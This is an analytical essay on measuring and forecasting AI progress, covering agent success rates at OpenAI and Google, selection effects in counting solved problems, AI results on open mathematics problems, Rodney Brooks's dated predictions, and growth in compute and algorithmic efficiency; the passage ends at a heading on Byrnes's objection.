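AI companies now publish data on how often AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, succeed at the work that staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

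The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves trained models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

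Google's results are also mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and says that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. According to a Russian summary of the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff delegate entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so people were still involved in about 88% of them.

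In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both companies' data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply because Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compared these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability. Among the models that METR had tested, the time horizon at 80% success doubled with each rise of about five ECI points, so a forecaster can convert a model's ECI score into a task length. Naam found that this method gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure.

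A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar result. It uses the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and assumes that each halving of task length multiplies the odds by the same factor. In March the odds were 0.30 for tasks of two to four hours and 0.15 for tasks twice as long, a factor of 2. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, a factor of only 1.6. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. Taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the shorter range gives the following figures.

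| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% estimates are only indicative because they are for tasks much shorter than the ones they were calculated from. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment. Still, the calculation may explain why people read the same data so differently. The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is within the range of METR's trend lines. The length they complete 80% of the time grew by less than a third, so agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. In *Misplaced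 panic over AI progress*, Marcus complained in May 2026 that a 50% success rate is no measure of reliability, and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%.

### Is the gap as large as it looks?

One reply to Naam is that the two kinds of task length are not comparable. METR's times are those of a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, while OpenAI's and Google's staff are experts on their own systems. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster. The full tenfold correction reduces the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold for OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold for Google. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, AI would close a 3.3-fold gap in about six months and a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. But the correction may well be smaller for many tasks, and that schedule requires real-world performance to improve as fast as benchmark performance.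 Naam says this did not happen between June and October.

Another reply is that success rates may understate how fast the agents are improving, because of the tasks staff choose to delegate. Staff may give an agent unusually difficult or vague work, partly because trying takes little effort, and they may delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents. Naam's adjustment covers ambiguous and impossible tasks, but not a gradual shift towards harder ones. Success rates can also overstate the agents' progress, if staff learn what they are good at and give them more of it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

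Even after these corrections some gap probably remains, because benchmark tasks are easier for reasons other than length. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. In its November update METR added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

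OpenAI's researchers have kept using agents despite their low success rates. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, up 62% from September. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae.

### Checking, rare cases and the cost of errors

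An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. In a simple model, a task takes a person T hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes C hours. The agent succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the person does the task. Delegating then takes C + (1 − s)T hours on average, which is less than T whenever s is greater than C ÷ T. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if handing it over and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes.

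Checking a self-driving car means watching the road for the whole journey, which takes as long as driving. The passenger saves no time until the car is dependable enough to need no checking. Similarly, a radiologist who has to examine every scan that AI has already read saves little time. This is one reason programmers can use AI daily while more impressive demonstrations in other fields lead to no everyday use for years.

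Some errors are hard to spot, which slows checking. TechRadar notes that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial correction. The need for checking mostly delays adoption, but it also makes the ability itself harder to improve. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by training them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

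Rare cases directly limit a system's abilities. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step of a 69-step task, it completes the task about half the time, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. To complete it 99% of the time, it would have to make mistakes about 69 times less often. A demonstration needs only one good run, so it reveals very little about how much more reliable the system must become.

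Rare cases on the road are also hard to measure. American traffic causes a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so by a standard statistical rule, a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death before its operator could be 95% confident that it was safer than average. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles when Lee and Avent made their bet.

A system has to be more reliable when its errors do more harm, even if its abilities are the same. Someone making an advertisement can discard three video clips and use the fourth, but a passenger can't discard a journey that goes wrong. Software falls in between, because people can catch a mistake before it does harm. At Google DeepMind, a person checks every code change before release.

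Laws, insurance and the habits of organisations also delay adoption more than they delay ability. The 2010 bet required the journey to be both possible and legal. In May 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, argues that such results will not by themselves persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised. But where rare cases are the problem, slow adoption can also hold back ability, because a small fleet of cars gives its developers fewer unusual situations to learn from.

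## Selection: which obstacles get counted

Any estimate of how fast AI overcomes obstacles depends on which obstacles go into it. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way people pick cases is related to the outcome. For example, divorce records alone would give far too short an estimate of how long marriages last, because they leave out lasting marriages. The argument from obstacles assumes a fair sample, so several selection effects can undermine it. Most make progress look faster than it was, but one makes it look slower.

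### Memorable examples and short-lived benchmarks

The clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti is a popular example of AI progress because newer models do so much better. Limitations that models still have after four years rarely come up because there is no improvement to show. Musk's missed dates for driverless cars are also famous, but people usually cite them to argue that progress is slow. In both cases, people have chosen the example to suit the conclusion.

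Benchmarks create a similar distortion even when nobody relies on memory. A test can tell the best models apart only if they pass some of it and fail a good part, so designers choose tasks slightly beyond current models' abilities. Once models saturate a test, designers replace it with a harder one. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes how OpenAI's researchers celebrated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on simple word problems, slightly below the 60% scored by children aged nine to twelve. In 2023 the company's best model passed the same test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. Researchers then moved on to high-school competitions.

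Researchers turned to these tests when models were getting close to solving them, so it is unsurprising that each lasted only a few years. People rarely build benchmarks on which every model would score zero for a decade, because they would be no use for tracking progress. The sequence is still good evidence of progress, because each test was harder than the one before, but the tests' short lives are not evidence that obstacles in general are short-lived. Second Thoughts describes a chart of benchmark scores that a reader in 2013 could have used to estimate speech recognition scores for 2015, but not to foresee that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

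### Tasks that a program can score

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of open problems, all unsolved when the collection appeared. Epoch AI chose problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a program can check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

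Most benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check, because grading answers by hand is slow and expensive. METR's researchers rated the messiness of their original tasks on a 16-point scale. According to Second Thoughts, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while the researchers rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. METR also left out areas where language models were struggling.

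This matters because ease of checking strongly affects how fast AI improves. Developers need automatic checking that takes little effort both to build tests and for reinforcement learning, which works best where success is clear. joelbkr suggests that this shared need is one reason METR's tasks have come to resemble training tasks. An average over past benchmarks therefore mostly covers the kinds of task on which AI improves fastest.

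### Problems that laboratories expect to solve

AI companies also decide which obstacles to work on. joelbkr thinks they choose fields in roughly descending order of cost-effectiveness, because building training tasks for every kind of problem is expensive. He thinks this explains why they concentrated early on software and AI research, and that they could redirect the effort later. If he is right, slow progress in another field may only mean that companies have not yet turned to it.

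The choice of targets is easier to see in mathematics. In early August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten open problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that there was no news of how many problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

Some reports give the number of problems attempted. *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job* (Clark, 2026) quotes a summary of a Google paper whose system attempted 353 of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (statements suspected to be true but not yet proved) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Understanding AI reports that at one point in 2026, AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems in FrontierMath, mostly the less interesting ones.

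In the largest attempt, in October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that it fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27%.

| System | Problems on the list | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
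| Google's system, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| All AI systems, FrontierMath open problems | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, any result | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |

These shares are low, but they come from some of the hardest questions that people have written down, and the last two probably understate what the model could do. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. Leech and colleagues also mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The difference between 45% and 9% is probably due in large part to which problems were on the list and how much effort each one got. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI released no data on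 the problems its agents failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

A count without a denominator can grow very quickly. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, people connected their AI agents to a website called Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 solutions by Monday. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many of the problems came from the same encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some agents had produced valid proofs for incorrectly stated questions.

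Publishing a list of open problems can also attract AI attempts to solve them. The mathematician Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field", since anyone can now paste a problem into a chatbot and wait an hour or two. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. An unlisted problem may therefore remain unsolved longer than a listed one of the same difficulty.

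### Why the remaining obstacles always look hard

A list of current obstacles contains only those that AI has not yet overcome, so it looks hard at any date, however fast progress is. This selection makes progress look slower than it is.

In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Both were among the six Millennium Prize Problems then unsolved, which The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had earlier described as being as far out of reach for AI as for people. The article also reported that AI had not solved a single problem in Epoch AI's two hardest categories, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough", so a reader could reasonably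 have concluded that AI had solved the easy problems and would now stall. In a comment included in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035.

The remaining obstacles can look hard even when they are no harder than the ones that have gone, as a small calculation makes clear.

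### Counting the obstacles that still stand

Suppose someone lists twenty obstacles on the same day, and each falls at a constant rate of 0.2 a year. How long they last then follows an exponential distribution with an average of five years. An obstacle's age makes no difference to how much longer it will last, so one that has already stood for three years will still last another five on average.

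The share still standing after t years is e^(−t/5), where e is about 2.718. After three years that is e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55, so about eleven obstacles remain and nine have fallen. The average time that those nine took is

5 − 3 × 0.55 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.35 years

A forecaster who looks only at solved cases will conclude that obstacles last about 16 months, when the true average is five years. The estimate is too low because it counts only obstacles solved within three years and leaves out the slower ones, which are censored cases. This happens even if the forecaster remembers every case accurately and doesn't pick flattering examples.

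The correction is to count the waiting time for all twenty obstacles, including the eleven still standing, and divide it by the number that fell:

(9 × 1.35 + 11 × 3) ÷ 9 ≈ 45 ÷ 9 = 5 years

In this example, the eleven remaining obstacles are exactly as difficult as the others were and have survived only by chance. A sceptic who looks only at those eleven will find that each has stood for three years, and may call them the truly difficult cases.

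Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, applied this kind of correction to real problems. In 2014, researchers at AI Impacts collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentions and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and they updated the list in 2020. They used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of conjectures still open at each age. The estimate starts at 100%, and at each age when conjectures were resolved, it drops by the fraction of those still open that were resolved then. An unsolved conjecture therefore counts for as long as it has been open. The resulting curve fits an exponential distribution with a half-life of 117 years, the time in which half of the conjectures are resolved. This implies an average life of about 169 years.

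Other selection effects remain even when the unsolved cases are counted. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are unusually hard, which would make the estimate too long for conjectures in general.

### When the easy cases go first

The correction recovers the right answer because all twenty obstacles fall at the same rate. Suppose instead that ten are easy and last one year on average, while the other ten are hard and last twenty.

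After three years about 9.5 of the easy obstacles have fallen, but only 1.4 of the hard ones. Together people have waited about 37.4 years for these and the remaining obstacles, so the pooled rate is 10.9 ÷ 37.4 ≈ 0.29 a year. This is an honest figure that includes every unsolved case. But about 8.6 of the 9.1 obstacles that remain are hard, so the rate for the remaining group is only

(0.5 × 1 + 8.6 × 0.05) ÷ 9.1 ≈ 0.10 a year

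A forecaster who used the pooled rate would expect about five of the nine obstacles to be overcome in the next three years, but the correct expectation is fewer than two. Even a complete and careful count can therefore overstate the speed of future progress when developers overcome the easy obstacles first, which is likely whenever they choose their own targets.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote that modern methods might clear up many of the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). From the start of 2024 to August 2025, the site changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved. The dates of these changes can be unreliable evidence of when the problems were solved. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and the site was updated only after someone found or verified the old solution.

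### Do better systems speed up the hard cases too?

A defender of the argument from obstacles can object that the last example keeps the rates fixed, while AI systems keep improving. Next year's models may be much more likely to solve a problem that this year's models have a 5% chance of solving.

The objection can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there are the same twenty obstacles, ten easy and ten hard, but the rate at which each is overcome doubles every year. The table shows the share of obstacles remaining at the start of each year that are overcome during that year.

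| Year | Rates stay constant | Rates double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 42% |
| 2 | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 12% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 44% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |

In both columns the share declines for three years because the easy obstacles are running out. The difference becomes clear only in the fourth year, when improvement in the column with doubling rates has overtaken the growing difficulty of the list. After five years, only one of the twenty obstacles is left in that column. A forecaster looking at the three years of decline could easily predict a stall just before the fastest period. The example assumes yearly doubling for illustration and is not evidence of how fast real rates grow.

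Some evidence supports the objection. joelbkr cites measurements by two METR colleagues, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, of how time horizons grow on different kinds of task. AI systems were much worse at some kinds, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen, but the rate of improvement was strikingly similar across kinds. If that holds generally, AI systems are still improving at the tasks they do badly. joelbkr treats the similar rate as a starting point and doesn't think it is literally true for all tasks. The comparison also included only kinds of task that researchers could measure.

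The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than most single cases because Yudkowsky and others had named it as a test long before a machine could attempt it. Yudkowsky says that earlier results left open whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other. One success cannot give a rate, but it does rule out the idea that AI was solving only the easy problems.

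Three kinds of data would help separate the two effects. The simplest is a list fixed at the start and followed for several years, so that the yearly shares can be compared as in the table. The second is expert ratings of each item's difficulty, made before anyone attempts it, since a rising rate among the items rated hardest could not come from easy cases going first. The third is results from developers who publish their failures and give successive models the same problems with the same budget, which would show how much of a gain comes from better models and how much from greater effort.

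*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, describes a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that Bloom selected, all open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The fixed list and budget rule out most of the choices a laboratory could otherwise make. But the list contains only problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve, so its first results may understate how fast AI would have solved Bloom's full collection.

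The other project has outside mathematicians write new problems for each round. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours to solve them without human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, also two more. Every answer from the one system built on an open-weight model had major errors. Laboratories could not pick the problems, but the organisers used only problems with a known solution of at most 12 pages. With only ten problems in each round, a gain of two could easily be due to chance or a slightly easier set.

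### The 100 most-discussed open problems

A list chosen by a rule is harder to bias. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most solved in a single year was four.

At Bergal's half-life of 117 years, about 0.3 out of 100 conjectures should be resolved in six months. The count of 32 is about a hundred times as many. The two lists are different, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction to the half-life would explain a gap that large. Because djbinder's rule picks problems by how much mathematicians discuss them, AI companies advertising their successes on obscure questions can't explain the result either.

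djbinder found no evidence that AI succeeds mainly on problems that can be settled by a single counterexample, which a computer can search for. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. They were also about a fifth of OpenAI's October results (78 of the 372, or 21%).

Several forms of selection could still affect the count:

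- Mentions depend on when someone counts them. If the count includes papers written after a solution, a newly solved problem will climb the ranking because so many people are writing about it.
- The six-month window ends just after an extraordinary run of results, and that run is the reason for making the count. The comparison with 1992 to 2025 reduces this concern but does not remove it.
- Famous problems attract the most effort. Laboratories had good reasons to spend heavily on exactly the problems that papers mention most, so the figure reflects spending as well as ability.
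- Problems overlap, and one proof can settle several entries. Alpöge's method, for example, also proves the generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis. The 32 resolutions may come from fewer than 32 separate advances.

djbinder also describes the recent solutions as the work of AI systems or of people with heavy AI assistance, so the count does not measure what AI does alone.

A different ranking gives a similar impression. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare pairs of problems by importance. OpenAI's October results included 90 of its 500 entries, or 18%, about twice the success rate on all 4,000 problems, so the important problems do not seem to have been out of reach. Solved problems keep their original rank in later editions, which prevents the list from filling up with unsolved ones. The ranking's weaknesses are that some of the ranking models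 are OpenAI's, that the edition has the same date as OpenAI's release, and that only 148 entries have a dated note on whether the problem is still open.

The greatest limitation of both lists is that they contain only mathematics problems. A rule for choosing the problems prevents selection bias within mathematics, but not in the choice of mathematics itself, which interested forecasters partly because AI was doing so well at it.

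The count could also test whether AI solves the easier problems first. If AI solves the remaining 68 problems at the same rate as the first 32, it will solve about 22 more by early June 2027. A much lower number would suggest that it had solved the easier ones first, provided that laboratories had not lost interest. A much higher number would suggest that better systems were making up for the greater difficulty of the remaining problems.

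### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score it every year until 2050. He marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. The list is a useful contrast to the mathematics counts because Brooks wrote it before the outcomes were known and has to account for the items that have not happened. People who argue from remembered examples tend to leave such items out.

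The robots on the list have made little progress. Brooks wrote in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), that no one had shown a robot that could dependably help an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed or washing. He also had not seen a plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house. He had predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, and there had been no such demonstration. He dismissed the videos of humanoid robots in tidy rooms as theatre.

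But most of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than" a given year, so only fast progress can prove them wrong. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is equally correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks often admits that his dates were far too optimistic even though they count as accurate. The scorecard therefore shows whether he was too pessimistic, but not how long these obstacles last.

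In the same post he scored seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 early, leaving 19 open. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" dates, and he counted all six as accurate. The seventh was that tourist flights to the edge of space would take off more than once a week by 2026, which was too optimistic. Scoring a 2028 prediction in 2026 means also forecasting that nothing will change in the next 18 months. He gives reasons for scoring early, and those for the care robots are good, but a fixed list is most useful when its author waits until each date to score it.

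Brooks also judges his own disputed cases. He had predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would take passengers between any two points they chose, even within a limited area. On an ordinary reading, Waymo had already proved him wrong. Brooks argues that Waymo has not delivered what companies promised in 2018, because remote staff can give the cars commands and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open, and he wants to claim accuracy in such cases. He reasons similarly about flying cars, which have turned into electric helicopters without wheels. His objections are reasonable, but he raised them after the event, and someone with the opposite view could have raised different ones. For another prediction, about whether driverless taxis will reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, he loosened his definition to include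 services like Waymo's, and he still expects to be right. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

The choice of topics matters more than any of these judgements. Brooks picked subjects where he thought the enthusiasts of 2018 were promising too much, and most of them involve machines that move through the physical world. His closest prediction to language models was about a conversational agent that could remember long-term context without falling into recognisable patterns. None of his AI predictions concerned making pictures, writing software or proving theorems, where AI has since advanced most. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a section on what has surprised him and what he missed eight years earlier. That January he also began scoring five new ten-year predictions, one of which is about language models.

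## How fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency have grown

A forecaster who extrapolates computing power must decide what to measure, though not which of AI's limitations to count. The main measurements of compute agree fairly well, but estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to more than tenfold.

### The four factors

The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on chips, how much performance each dollar buys and how long the chips run. Algorithmic efficiency is the fourth factor:

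effective compute = spending on chips × performance per dollar × length of the run × algorithmic efficiency

The growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the leading language models has risen 3.5-fold a year. This cost depends on both the number of chips and the length of the run, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020.

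The contribution of longer training runs to compute growth is hard to isolate. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox used Epoch AI's data to revise an older forecasting model. He put yearly growth at 2.5-fold for spending, 1.35- to 1.6-fold for performance per dollar and four- to fivefold for compute. Spending and performance per dollar together account for 3.4- to 4-fold growth, so longer runs could have added anything from nothing to about 1.5-fold a year. Growth of 1.5-fold a year couldn't last long, because a three-month run would take ten months after three years.

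Estimates of total training compute are closer together. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year, while Epoch AI's latest figure is fivefold. The estimates cover different sets of models and periods. Over three years they imply growth of between 64-fold and 125-fold, so picking the wrong one would put a forecast off by a factor of about two.

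The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster in the past. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites an estimate that it grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about eightfold a year. Chips improved far more slowly, so most of the growth came from spending more and spreading runs over more chips, both of which are easier when the runs are small.

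Growth in training compute can also pause. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, and performed about as well. The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, and a single year can be well above or below it. It is also twice the growth rate of the computing power sold each quarter, so the leading training runs take a growing share of the supply, which can't continue indefinitely.

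### Chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance of AI chips per inflation-adjusted dollar grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It fitted this trend to data on 24 chips, dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them.

Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. Extrapolating in mid-2024 from the preceding 18 months would have badly underestimated growth over the next 18, and extrapolating at the end of 2025 from the most recent 18 could overestimate it. For a forecast of a year or less, knowing when the next generation of chips will ship helps more than knowing the average growth rate.

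The figures also have weaknesses. Epoch AI used the peak speeds that manufacturers publish, which real training runs rarely reach, and counted chips from the date of sale, although some were not yet running. It priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies paid to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's, whose price includes profit. Nvidia accounted for most of the spending, so a change in its profit margins would change the trend even if the chips stayed the same.

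A longer record gives a somewhat slower rate. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. Among the chips that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, though this may only show that researchers moved to better chips over time. Both rates are far slower than the 25-fold improvement every five years that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed for graphics chips. Over nearly twenty years, the measured average improvement has stayed between about a third and a half a year.

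### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by choosing a fixed score and calculating how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen.

Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train later neural networks to match the score of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute to match that score. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

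Small training choices affected the measured efficiency gain. Adjusting how quickly the models learned often made the newer designs look two to four times more efficient. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after two-thirds of its training. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was too low for AI as a whole. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. Their method also measures progress only after some system has reached a given score, so it misses the advances that made that score possible. They guessed that a 2013 game-playing program would have needed at least a thousand times more compute to match AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players of the board game Go.

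Ho and colleagues used statistics. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, and compared how well each model predicted the next word. Their equation for a model's error is:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying the two factors together gives the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

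Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which later writers usually round to three. Continuing the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of 22,000-fold, but they warn that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

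Their estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but they can differ widely. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In his later Epoch AI article, Ho accepts this as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

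### What the experiments found

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one part of a model and keeping the rest the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this with small language models. It tested the main refinements since 2017, such as newer ways of encoding word positions, and most saved less than half the compute. The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold.

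The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers was different because it grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. The other gain that depended on size added a further 3.7-fold. It came from a 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

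Including the 2.6-fold gain from everything else, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. This is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. The estimate is still rough because it extrapolates from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

If a design's advantage grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word, and change nothing else. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer of the same size, because they are always twice as efficient as that transformer.

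A curve fitted to recent transformers already includes the benefit of training them at larger scale. Forecasters who then multiply compute growth by 3 for algorithmic progress count the same gain twice when part of that 3 comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs.

### Byrnes's objection

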